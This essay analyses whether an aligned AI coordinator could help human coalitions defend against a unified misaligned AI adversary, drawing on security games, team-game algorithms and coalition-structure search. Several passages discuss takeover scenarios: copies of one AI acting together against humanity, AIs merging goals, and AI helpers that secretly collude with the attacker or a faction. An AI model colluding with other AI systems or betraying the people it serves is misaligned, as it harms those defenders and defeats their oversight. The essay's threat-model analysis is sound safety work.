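# Aligned AI as a coordinator for human coalitions facing a unified AI adversary

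## The computational handicap and the proposal to remove it

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some AI safety researchers worry about an AI system that has goals its makers did not intend and runs as many copies at once, all working to the same plan. Its human opponents would be firms, agencies and states with separate aims. To act together, they would have to find partners, agree on a plan and keep to it. One proposed remedy is for a second AI system, which the defenders trust, to do this work for them. In this section, "coordinator" means that second system, "members" means the people or organisations it serves, and "unified adversary" means an opponent with one goal and one plan.

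A harbour might have forty sites worth protecting, including fuel tanks, an electricity substation and the control room for the cranes. A coast guard, a port police force, a power company and several terminal operators each guard some of them. The attacker is one AI running as ten thousand copies. When one copy finds an unlocked gate or an unpatched computer, the others can act on it at once, and no copy needs paying or persuading. The defenders have to decide who shares patrols and warnings with whom, and the number of options grows quickly with the number of organisations. If each organisation can pick one of five schedules, two organisations have 25 joint schedules, ten have nearly 10 million, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Choosing partners is no easier, since twenty organisations can form 190 pairs but more than a million groups.

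Apart from the AI attacker, the case is close to ordinary practice. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, by Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, starts from the observation that the Coast Guard and several police departments each schedule their own boats at the port of New York. The paper illustrates the resulting loss of protection with two boats and three targets in a row. One boat can guard the left or middle target, and the other can guard the middle or right. The attacker knows how often each target is guarded, but not where the boats will be that day, and strikes the target guarded least often. A single scheduler for both boats can choose at random each day among three arrangements (left and middle, left and right, middle and right), so that each target is guarded two days in three.

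If the two services draw separately, each guards its own outer target with probability *p* and the middle one otherwise. The middle target is unguarded when both boats are at the outer targets, which happens with probability *p*², so it is guarded with probability 1 − *p*². The services do best by making all three targets equally safe, which requires *p* = 1 − *p*². This gives *p* = 0.618, compared with 0.667 for the single scheduler. The difference comes entirely from days when both boats guard the middle target and one is wasted.

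This contest is zero-sum, up to a constant, because whatever the attacker gains, the defenders lose. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player does better by changing its own strategy alone. In a zero-sum game between two sides, a side that plays its equilibrium strategy gets at least a fixed amount, however clever its opponent is. Even an attacker of unlimited intelligence that knows the coordinated schedule fails two times in three. This guarantee is useful when the opponent may be smarter than the defender, but it no longer applies if the AI bribes a boat crew or reads the day's draw off a hacked computer, because the model doesn't include those moves. The members' dealings with one another are not zero-sum, since they all gain from cooperating but disagree about who should bear the burden. Such games often have several equilibria, some of them worse for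 everybody than others.

The losses can be much larger than in the three-target example. Jiang and colleagues ran simulations on a map of Boston's port, with two defenders, one boat each, and randomly drawn target values. When the targets had similar values, the defenders lost less than 4% on average with the best pair of independent schedules. When some shared targets mattered far more than the rest, the loss passed 30%, and it reached 70% if one defender fixed its schedule first and ignored the other. These results assume that the defenders want the same thing. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* measures the loss when each defender pursues its own interests instead. The loss grows without limit as defenders join in simple models but levels off in a more general one, so an extra defender does not necessarily make the handicap worse.

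Computing accounts for less of the handicap than the name suggests. An AI that directs twenty teams with five options each faces the same 95 trillion joint plans as twenty agencies do, and finding the best schedule can be computationally hard even for a single defender who owns every boat. But a single planner doesn't have to look for partners, bargain over shares, check promises or guess what others are hiding. Separation did add to the computation in the port study. Existing software could find the best pooled schedule, but finding the best pair of independent schedules took so much more computation that the study was limited to two boats.

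### Would the adversary act as one?

Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued that AIs will probably coordinate with each other more easily, and on a larger scale, than humans can. In his example, two AIs merge their utility functions, *U*₁ and *U*₂, which score outcomes by how much each AI wants them. The AIs agree on a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and each rewrites itself to maximise *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂ while the other checks the rewriting. Alternatively, they build a successor with the combined function and give it their resources. Either way a single goal remains, so neither AI has a motive to cheat and no agreement needs enforcing. Humans cannot merge in this way because nobody can verify that another person's wishes have changed.

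Wei Dai argues that humans should not count on the laws AIs use among themselves for protection, as the economist Robin Hanson had hoped, because AIs that can merge don't need such laws. He also pointed out that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, seemingly cannot merge with an AI that is not corrigible or that answers to different people. If he is right, the safeguards that make a coordinator trustworthy would also stop two coordinators built by rival states from merging in the way their adversaries could.

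Commenters on the post raised several doubts. Software that can copy itself anywhere might break its agreements and escape punishment, whereas people have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide. AI minds could also differ from one another far more than human minds do, which would leave them less common ground and make them less predictable to each other. A neural network may have no separate utility function that could be averaged with another's. An AI that offers its code for inspection can choose which code to show. The parties could also haggle over the weight *w*.

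The main counter-argument in the same discussion was that developers will be able to search a much wider range of possible minds than biological evolution did, and that minds which coordinate well will win out because coordination is useful. This is a fair reason to expect good coordination among AIs eventually, but it gives little reason to expect it from the systems of any particular year. Neither side offered experimental evidence.

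These doubts mostly concern AIs with different origins, whereas copies of one AI may have no differences to merge away. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes a scenario built on copies. It supposes that training the first AI able to do a remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

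Karnofsky assumes that the copies would act together, without arguing for it. In a footnote, he says only that there seem to be many ways they could, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. Cold Takes depends on this assumption to answer the objection that a world with many AI owners would have a balance of power. It replies that if the AIs share aims that humans do not and are willing to coordinate, what matters is the total strength of AIs against that of humans, regardless of who owns them.

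It is reasonable to assume by default that copies of one system share a goal, provided the goal comes from training and not from the instructions each copy receives. Even so, agents with identical values can coordinate badly when they are cut off from each other or have seen different information. Whether AIs from competing developers would share a goal is an open question, so a defence planned only against a perfectly unified adversary may not fit the one humans actually face.

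### What "hard to compute" means

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, here the number of coalition members, *n*. Growth is polynomial if the work rises as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², where doubling the membership quadruples the work. It is exponential if each extra member multiplies the work by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ, where each one doubles it. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, a task of *n*² steps takes 2.5 millionths of a second for 50 members, and one of 2ⁿ steps takes 13 days. For 100 members, the first takes 10 millionths of a second and the second takes 40 trillion years, which is too long for faster hardware to make practical.

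A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The standard example is 3-SAT, which consists of a list of yes-or-no decisions and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a choice for three of the decisions and is satisfied if at least one of those choices is made. It is quick to check whether a proposed set of decisions satisfies every rule, but finding such a set may be slow, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method that always works. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated as open on 28 November 2026.

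Researchers believe that no such method exists partly because many people have looked for one and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives that reason and another it describes as more compelling, which is that a fast method for 3-SAT would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. It is sensible not to rely on failed searches alone, because two other hardness conjectures that lacked this second kind of support were disproved in the autumn of 2026.

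The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger claim about 3-SAT, held that every method for solving a 3-SAT problem with *n* variables needs about 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, with a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. A coordinator would gain little from this directly. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The best exact algorithms for that problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. Translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new method to help.

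NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, and typical cases can be far easier. Practical solvers handle many large 3-SAT problems quickly but get stuck on others. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from code-breaking, real-world problems that still need P = NP are running out. A defender should discount this claim somewhat, because an intelligent opponent might try to pick harder inputs than would arise naturally.

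The other way around hardness is approximation, which means accepting an answer within a known distance of the best one. For the travelling salesman problem, if a detour is never shorter than the direct road, a fast method guarantees a trip at most 50% longer than the shortest. But Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the Unique Games Conjecture, which another OpenAI proof settled that October, implies that for a whole range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than one standard approximation technique is NP-hard. Still, a harbour does not need the best possible patrol schedule, and the same kind of hardness prevents its attacker from computing the best possible attack.

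### The proposal and its six premises

If the planning is manageable, a coordinator's usefulness depends on how much it helps with finding partners and bargaining, which a unified adversary doesn't have to do. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that once thinking takes few resources, AI tools could explore a large range of possible agreements and examine what different potential coalitions would think of each. In the harbour, a coordinator might draft ten thousand patrol-sharing agreements. For each one, it would estimate how the coast guard would fare by leaving alone, how the coast guard and the power company would fare by leaving together, and so on through the groups that matter. It would discard any agreement that some group would rather leave. Forethought also lists negotiation tools that process confidential information without revealing it, and AI inspectors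 that check compliance without leaking what they see. Its examples are mainly about laboratories and states that want to avoid racing each other, not about a coalition under attack.

No single text contains the full argument that a coordinator would cancel the advantage the adversary gets from being unified. The argument below is a reconstruction from the works above and from research on team games, coalition formation and AI mediation.

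1. The handicap is real: a unified adversary avoids costs of finding partners, agreeing and enforcing that human defenders must pay.
2. The handicap affects outcomes: defenders lose contests, or lose more in them, because of those costs and not only because the adversary has more resources or skill.
3. A coordinator can compute good enough coalitions, plans and agreements in the time available.
4. Members will inform the coordinator truthfully and follow what it recommends.
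5. The coordinator is not a worse danger than the one it meets.
6. The coordinator is in use before the adversary strikes.

Premise 2 is easy to accept too quickly. Coordination raised the protection of each target in the three-target example from 0.618 to 0.667, but an attacker who makes ten attempts on ten separate days still gets through at least once with probability 98.3% against the coordinated boats, compared with 99.2% against the uncoordinated ones. Coordination therefore hardly helps if a single breach is fatal, though it prevents about one in eight breaches, which is useful if each does limited damage. The same worry applies on a larger scale with Karnofsky's numbers, since several hundred million capable copies might win even against perfectly organised defenders.

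One of premises 3 and 4 can hold without the other. *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, by Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, studies defenders who face a common attacker but care about different targets. It proves that a plan that keeps all the defenders in one coalition always exists and can be found in polynomial time, although finding every stable arrangement is NP-hard. But its definition of stability assumes that if some defenders leave, those who remain will join forces to punish them. The paper also cites an earlier result that voluntary collaboration among all the defenders is often impossible under any mechanism. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar view on practical grounds. In their view, pooling the boats is the simplest and most effective solution, but it seems unrealistic to expect the New York Police Department and the Coast Guard to agree to it.

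On premise 5, Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small cliques take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs that humans turn to for help may be coordinating with the attacker. On premise 6, Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could determine whether protective tools arrive before the dangers they are meant to guard against.

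The result depends on which premise is false. If the coordinator finds only mediocre plans, or half its members ignore it, the defenders are still somewhat better off than they were before. But a coordinator that secretly serves the adversary, or a faction among the members, would leave the defenders worse off than having none, because it has every member's plans and secrets in one place.

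## Joint plans against one opponent, with and without a coordinator

Game theorists model defenders who want exactly the same thing and face a single opponent as an adversarial team game. Every team member receives the same payoff, and the adversary receives the opposite. Members have nothing to bargain over, because none can gain at a teammate's expense. The remaining questions are how much members lose by acting separately and whether a coordinator could compute a good joint plan for them.

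The standard measure of a team's strength is its best guaranteed payoff, which is the highest average payoff it can secure against an adversary that picks the response that hurts it most. The team first settles how its members will act, including any probabilities they will use. The adversary then chooses its response, knowing those probabilities but not the results of the random draws.

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares teams with different means of communication. Without a device, members can agree in advance on the probability of each action, but each member then makes its own random draws. A correlation device randomly draws one joint plan for the whole team before play begins and sends each member its part, which covers every situation that member may face. It sends nothing during play. A communication device keeps working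 during play, so members can report what they see and receive instructions in reply.

Adding a correlation device, or replacing it with a communication device, never lowers the team's guaranteed payoff *v*. With a correlation device, the team can still play as if it had none by having the device draw each member's plan independently. With a communication device, it can do anything a correlation device allows by having the device draw a joint plan at the start and disregarding every report. Therefore *v*(none) ≤ *v*(correlation) ≤ *v*(communication).

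### Three defenders and ten sites

Suppose three defenders and one attacker each pick one of ten sites at the same time. It takes all three defenders to hold a site, so they get a payoff of 1 if they all pick the site under attack and 0 otherwise.

Without a device, if each defender chooses a site uniformly at random, all three land on the attacked site with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. No other probabilities guarantee more. Each defender's ten probabilities add up to 1, so their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is at most 0.1. The chance that all three meet at a given site is the product of their probabilities for that site, so the geometric mean of the ten meeting chances is at most 0.001. At least one site therefore has a meeting chance of 0.001 or less, and the attacker chooses such a site.

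A correlation device picks one site at random and sends the choice to all three defenders, who now win with probability 0.1. No correlated plan can guarantee more, because the probabilities of all three meeting at each site add up to at most 1, and the attacker again chooses the site where that probability is smallest.

The defenders have trouble because they need to predict each other's choices while keeping the attacker from predicting them. If the attacker had to commit to its probabilities first, the defenders could all go to the site it was most likely to attack and win at least one time in ten, without any device. The order of commitment makes no difference in a zero-sum contest between two individual players. It can matter in team games, as Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*.

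In the game so far, a communication device adds nothing because no teammate sees anything worth reporting. Celli and Gatti's examples add a spy to the team, who observes the adversary's move but has no useful action of their own. Suppose the attacker at the ten sites moves first and a fourth teammate, the spy, sees where it goes. A correlation device has stopped sending signals by then, so the team still gets 0.1. With a communication device, the spy reports the site, all three defenders go there, and they win every time.

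| Guaranteed payoff | No device | Correlation device | Communication device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three defenders | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Three defenders and a lookout | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

Neither improvement requires an AI. Three crews with copies of the same secret list of random digits would get the 0.1, and a lookout with a radio would get the 1. An AI coordinator is useful when it is less obvious which joint plans the team should draw from, or what conflicting reports imply.

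### How much a team can lose

In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) defined the price of uncorrelation as the payoff a team can guarantee with correlated play divided by the payoff it can guarantee without it. At the ten sites, this ratio is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. They proved that the ratio never exceeds *m*^(*n*−2) in one-shot games with payoffs between 0 and 1, where *m* is the number of actions open to each player and *n* is the number of players, including the adversary. In a one-shot game, everybody acts once and at the same time.

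The ten-site game reaches this limit, since 10^(4−2) = 100, and so does every game of the same form. If *n* − 1 team members must all match the attacker, they guarantee 1/*m* with a correlation device and 1/*m*^(*n*−1) without one, a ratio of *m*^(*n*−2).

No game is worse, because any correlated plan that guarantees *v* can be converted into separate draws that guarantee at least *v*/*m*^(*n*−2). One member, Anna, chooses each action as often as she would under the correlated plan. Each of the other *n* − 2 members chooses uniformly among the actions that the plan ever gives them, so each of those actions has a probability of at least 1/*m*. If the correlated plan uses a combination of actions with probability *q*, Anna plays her part in it with probability at least *q*, and each of the others plays theirs with probability at least 1/*m*. The combination then comes up with probability at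 least *q*/*m*^(*n*−2). Since no payoff is negative, the team's guarantee shrinks by at most the same factor.

The conversion could also serve as a fallback for members who lose contact with their coordinator. In random games, Basilico and colleagues found that on average it kept more than 80% of the payoff that their best optimiser could find for two-member teams, and more than 60% for teams of three or four.

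Each extra member multiplies the limit by *m*. For twenty agencies with five schedules each, the limit is 5¹⁹, or about 19 trillion. But few games come close to their limit. In the example of two patrol boats and three targets, each boat has two options, so the limit is 2, but the actual price is 0.667 / 0.618, or about 1.08.

Basilico and colleagues measured the price of uncorrelation in randomly generated games with two to four team members. It was generally close to 1. With two members and many actions, it settled at about 1.15, although the theoretical maximum for the largest of those games was 150. The exception was a family of games based on price competition between firms, where correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

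Celli and Gatti ran a similar test comparing a communication device with a correlation device on random multi-stage games with two team members and two options at each decision. In games with 2,048 possible endings, the ratio between the team's guaranteed payoffs with the two devices can exceed 45 in the worst case, but it averaged below 2 in the test. The gap was larger when the players could see less of what had happened.

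The defenders' handicap can be large despite these averages. In a large one-shot game with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a team that chooses at random gets about 0.5 against any attack. No plan can get more than 1, so coordination can do little more than double the team's payoff. At the ten sites, by contrast, only one in a thousand combinations of the defenders' choices succeeds against a given attack, so choosing at random almost always fails.

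The size of the handicap therefore depends on how rare successful combinations are. The simulations of Boston's port fit this pattern, since the losses were large only when a few shared targets mattered most. An intelligent adversary can also partly choose where and when to attack, and would look for situations in which defenders have to match each other exactly. Random games leave out this choice, so their averages probably understate the handicap.

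Even when the price of uncorrelation is high, defenders with a correlation device can still lose most of the time. The device makes the three defenders a hundred times more likely to win, but their chance of winning is still only 0.1. Sharing what the lookout saw raises it to 1, which accounts for most of the absolute improvement.

### Finding the best joint plan

In a one-shot game with a correlation device, the best plan is the solution to a linear program. This is a problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers can solve it in polynomial time. For the ten sites, the unknowns are the guaranteed payoff *v* and the probability *p*(*a*) of each of the 1,000 combinations of defenders' choices. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is the team's payoff from combination *a* against attack *b*, the program maximises *v* subject to one condition for each attack:

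Σ *p*(*a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *v*, with the sum taken over all combinations *a*.

Without a device, every *p*(*a*) must be a product of three separate probabilities, so the conditions are no longer linear. Finding the best plan is then FNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for problems that require a solution rather than a yes-or-no answer. Even in the small patrol-boat example, the best probability for each boat is the irrational number (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

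Most real contests have several stages, and members learn different things along the way. Celli and Gatti proved that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if the team has a communication device. Their method rewrites the game so that each member knows everything any teammate has seen or done. One imaginary player with a perfect memory could then make all the team's moves, so the contest becomes an ordinary two-player game and linear programming works again.

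When a team has only a correlation device, solving a game with several stages is FNP-hard, even for a team of two. Members cannot share what they see, so a single player standing in for the team would have to forget what one member knew whenever another member moved. The device has to choose among complete joint plans. A member who may face twenty situations, with two options in each, has about a million plans, so a team of three has about 10¹⁸ joint plans.

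Celli and Gatti also proved that the best mixture needs only a few of these plans, at most as many as the adversary has sequences of actions. Their algorithm for finding them starts with one joint plan and works out the adversary's best strategy against it. It then searches for the joint plan that does best against that strategy, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the search finds no new plan. The search step is itself hard, and so is approximating its best answer beyond a certain accuracy. Within an hour, the algorithm could solve games with more than 2,000 possible endings, whereas the method for communication devices could handle more than 16,000.

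A coordinator that stays in contact with its members therefore gets better results from an easier computation, because communication removes the difficulty caused by separate information. This supports premise 3, the claim that a coordinator can compute plans in the time available, but the computation is polynomial only in the size of the full description of the game. A table for twenty agencies with five schedules each has 95 trillion combinations for every possible attack. Basilico and colleagues point out that this description grows exponentially with the size of the team, and that large teams will need approximations.

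### Algorithms since 2023

Finding any equilibrium of a team game, whether or not it is the best one for the team, is thought to be easier than finding the team's best guaranteed payoff. Anagnostides and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium by adjusting the members' probabilities in small steps. It takes time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the error allowed. No known method reaches very high precision quickly.

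An equilibrium may be worth very little to the team, though. Suppose all three defenders always go to site 4 and the attacker always goes to site 7. No defender gains by moving to site 7 alone, because holding a site takes all three. Nobody has a reason to change, and the team gets 0. Basilico and colleagues used a game of this kind to show that a team's worst equilibrium can be infinitely worse than its best. Separate AI advisers, each improving one member's choices, could get stuck in the same way, but a coordinator could avoid this by moving all three defenders at once.

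*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster exact method for teams that can only prepare in advance. Its example is two poker players who secretly team up against a third. An imaginary coordinator sees the bets but not the cards. Before each teammate's move, it gives that player a rule specifying an action for every card they might hold, and the player takes the action listed for their card. The coordinator sees the action and can rule out the cards for which it had prescribed a different one. The teammates don't need to communicate during the game, because they can sample the coordinator's whole strategy together beforehand and each simulate it privately.

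The method's running time depends on how much the teammates' information differs. Each round takes time proportional to at most *H*(*b* + 1)^(*k*+1), where *H* is the number of positions in the game, *b* is the largest number of options at any decision, and *k* measures the private information. If two teammates each hold one of three cards in the simplest version of the game, *k* is 6. With two options per decision, the multiplier on *H* is 3⁷, or 2,187. With twelve cards, *k* is 24 and the multiplier is about 850 billion.

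The experiments show the same dependence. On a poker game with 1.3 million positions but little private information (*k* = 4), the new method found a very accurate solution in less than a minute, while an earlier method had not finished after six hours. On the twelve-card game, which has only 33,001 positions, the new method ran out of memory and the earlier one finished in under two seconds. A coordinator would need both kinds of algorithm and would have to judge which suits its problem.

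Carminati and colleagues also considered an adversary that is itself a team whose members cannot communicate. Under standard assumptions, finding the best correlated strategies is then harder than NP-complete problems, so in this one respect a unified adversary is easier to plan against.

Some of the paper's limits on future progress have lost their support. If the exponential time hypothesis was true, one of them ruled out any method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in *k*. The October 2026 refutation of that hypothesis solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in time that Aaronson gives as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). It removes the reason to think a faster algorithm for team games is impossible, though it doesn't supply one. Another limit, on how far the role of *b* can be reduced, rests on a weaker assumption that the refutation leaves open.

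### Plans that unfold over time

The results above measure difficulty relative to the size of a fully written-out game tree. Planners usually start from a much shorter description, such as a list of states, actions and probabilities from which a computer could generate the tree. Planning for a team is much harder relative to the size of this shorter description.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied teams with no adversary. The world changes state with known probabilities that depend on every member's actions. Each member sees only its own partial observations, and all members share one reward. Deciding whether any joint plan can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more members. This means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer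 can check in exponential time. Adding an adversary could not make the worst case easier, since the adversary might have only one possible move, which leaves the original problem unchanged.

Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so this hardness result rules out any polynomial-time method for the planning problem, even if P turns out to equal NP.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles, under rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. Two team members go into separate rooms. Each learns the position of one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it. If the two squares are the same, the answers must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must be compatible. The members can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the entire grid, and the grid may be exponentially larger than the description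 of the puzzle. If they could talk, they would only need to agree on tiles for their two squares.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts the joint plans available to two members who each have two actions and receive one of two observations per step. They have 16,384 joint plans over three steps, about a billion over four, and about 5 × 10¹⁸ over five. The number grows doubly exponentially because the number of histories a member might see grows exponentially, and each history needs its own instruction.

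If members can share every observation instantly and without penalty, the team can plan as a single agent. If the pooled observations identify the state of the world exactly, planning takes polynomial time, although the time still grows with the number of combinations of members' actions. If some of the state stays hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems have no polynomial-time method, but they have not proved it. Communication therefore removes the difficulty that has been proved, though planning may still be intractable when some of the state is hidden.

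Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, classified team problems by how much the members observe and what it costs them to communicate. That cost makes a large difference to how hard the problems are. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that for every class of problem they considered, adding communication left the worst case as hard as before. This is compatible with the result for free communication, because when messages take time or money, the team also has to plan when a message is worth sending, and members still have incomplete information between messages.

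An example from Garrido-Merchán illustrates how much sharing observations can help. Two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors, and each gets a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A planner that sees both clues averages 6. If the rescuers cannot talk, their best plan depends on the penalty for splitting up. When the penalty is 20, they should ignore their clues and always enter the same door, which averages 0. When it is 2, each should follow their own clue, which averages 5.36.

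The clues are equally good in both versions, so the value of a coordinator depends on how much the rescuers lose by acting at cross purposes. Very little communication may be enough. If one rescuer tells the other which door its clue favours and both go there, they average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, the same as the planner with both clues. The second clue doesn't raise the average because the two clues cancel out when they disagree.

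### Shared goals, secure links and a known game

These results assume that all team members have identical payoffs. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) makes explicit that the team can be treated as one player only under this assumption. The assumption is also why Celli and Gatti need no safeguards against false reports, since a member gains nothing by lying to a device that maximises the payoff they all share. Firms and states with different aims would need agreements that they have reason to keep, and the algorithms above do not search for those.

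The communication results also assume that messages arrive instantly and in full. Suppose the lookout's message reaches each of the three defenders in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and anyone who misses it goes to a site that a correlation device drew beforehand. All three messages arrive with probability 0.729. If at least one fails, the team still wins when the site drawn beforehand is the one under attack, which adds 0.027. The guaranteed payoff therefore falls from 1 to about 0.76. If it took twenty defenders to hold a site, and each message were still 90% likely to arrive in time, the guaranteed payoff would be only 0.21.

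Links must be private as well as fast, since an attacker that reads the coordinator's instructions can strike elsewhere. Preparation can make up for some of the lack of privacy. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one teammate sees a secret bit and sends a one-bit message that both its partner and the adversary can read. The team wins if the partner guesses the secret bit correctly and the adversary does not. Without a shared random draw, the team wins one time in four. If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the message will be true or reversed, the partner always knows the answer and the adversary has to guess, so the team wins half the time. A correlation device can therefore give teammates secret keys in advance, which they can use later to communicate over an open channel.

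Finally, the algorithms need a full description of the game: who can act, what they can do, what each member will see and what every outcome is worth. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) tries to relax this requirement by having teams learn from practice. Before each game, all members receive the same random signal, and each member's neural network learns how to respond to it. In small matching games and a simple patrol game, the teams learned coordinated play that earlier learning methods had missed. They still needed a simulator to practise against the opponent.

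*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the game itself. For teams with unequal information, it looks for strategies that keep the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight as small as possible, a criterion called minimax regret. Such a strategy can protect a team that is unsure which of several known games it is playing. It offers no guarantee against a move that appears in none of those games, and a more capable adversary is likely to find such moves first.

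## Computing which defenders should work together

The algorithms for team games start from a team that already exists. A coordinator for a harbour, or for a group of states, would first have to work out who should team up with whom. Computer scientists call this problem coalition structure generation. Its input is a value *v*(*S*) for every possible group *S* of members, which measures what that group could achieve by working together. Its output is a coalition structure, which places each member in exactly one group. The best structure is the one whose groups have the highest total value.

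Suppose a coast guard (C), a port police force (P), an electricity company (E) and a terminal operator (T) share a harbour, and the value of a group is the number of break-ins it would prevent each year. The four members can form 15 different groups and, by coincidence, there are also 15 ways to divide all four into separate groups.

| Division | Total value |
|---|---|
| C, P, E, T | 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 |
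| CP, E, T | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 |
| CE, P, T | 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 |
| CT, P, E | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 |
| PE, C, T | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 |
| PT, C, E | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 |
| ET, C, P | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 |
| CP, ET | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| CE, PT | 7 + 6 = 13 |
| CT, PE | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| CPE, T | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| CPT, E | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| CET, P | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| PET, C | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| CPET | 11 |

The best division pairs the coast guard with the electricity company and the police with the terminal operator. It separates the most valuable pair, the coast guard and the police, because the electricity company and the terminal operator achieve little without them. A coordinator that started with everyone separate and always made the most useful merger would pair the coast guard with the police and then stop at a total of 12, since any further merger would lower the total.

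These invented values reflect an assumption that large groups have drawbacks, such as incompatible radios, longer meetings and more people who might leak the patrol times. If merging two groups never lowered their combined value, the coordinator could put everybody together and skip the search. So the problem matters only to the extent that size has drawbacks. A good coordinator would remove some of them by taking over the scheduling and the meetings, but not the risk of leaks.

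### Exact methods

Ten members can be divided into coalitions in 115,975 ways, and 20 members in 51,724,158,235,372 ways. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2014) gives the figure for 20 members to show why the divisions shouldn't be checked one by one. At a billion divisions a second, checking them all would take about 14 hours for 20 members and about 27 million years for 30.

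Dynamic programming does much better by solving small groups first and reusing the answers. C, P and E can stay together (10) or split into CP and E (11), CE and P (9), or PE and C (8), so the method stores 11 as the most these three can achieve. With a figure stored for every smaller group, it has to compare only eight options for the whole harbour. It can keep all four together, or split them into two parts in one of seven ways and add the stored figures. The split into CE and PT gives 13.

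In each split the method considers, every member is in the first part, in the second part, or outside the group being split. With three possibilities per member, the method takes about 3ⁿ steps for *n* members. At a billion steps a second, 20 members take 3.5 seconds, 30 take a little over two days, and 40 take 385 years. Memory runs out too, because the standard version keeps three tables with 2ⁿ entries each, which is more than a trillion per table for 40 members.

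Rahwan and colleagues point out that 3ⁿ is polynomial in the size of the input, since the input already contains 2ⁿ − 1 values and 3ⁿ is roughly (2ⁿ)^1.58. The calculation is therefore fairly fast relative to the size of its input, and the difficulty is that the input itself grows exponentially with n.

A defender under attack also needs an answer before the calculation ends, and dynamic programming gives none until it finishes. Rahwan and colleagues designed an alternative that can be stopped at any time and still give an answer. It sorts divisions by the sizes of their groups. Twenty-four members can be divided in about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ ways, but there are only 1,575 patterns of sizes, and a quick scan of the values gives an upper limit for each pattern. In the harbour, the best trio is worth 10 and the best single member 3, so any division into a trio and a single member is worth at most 13,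 whether or not that trio and that member overlap. Once the coordinator has found the division into CE and PT, it can skip all four divisions with that pattern of a trio and a single member.

With 27 members, this method found the best division in 0.175% of the time the fastest earlier method took. Just after the scan, it could usually guarantee a division worth at least 40% of the best one. In the hardest test with 25 members, it reached 90% of the best value in about a tenth of the time it needed to find the best division.

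Later exact methods combine the two approaches. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such method was faster than the previous fastest methods on every type of value tested. But making a program with 3ⁿ steps a thousand times faster lets it handle only about six more members in the same time.

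### Thousands of members, without a guarantee

*A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of a leading exact method at 30 to 40 members. The paper's own program, SALDAE, can handle thousands because it does not guarantee finding the best way to divide them into groups.

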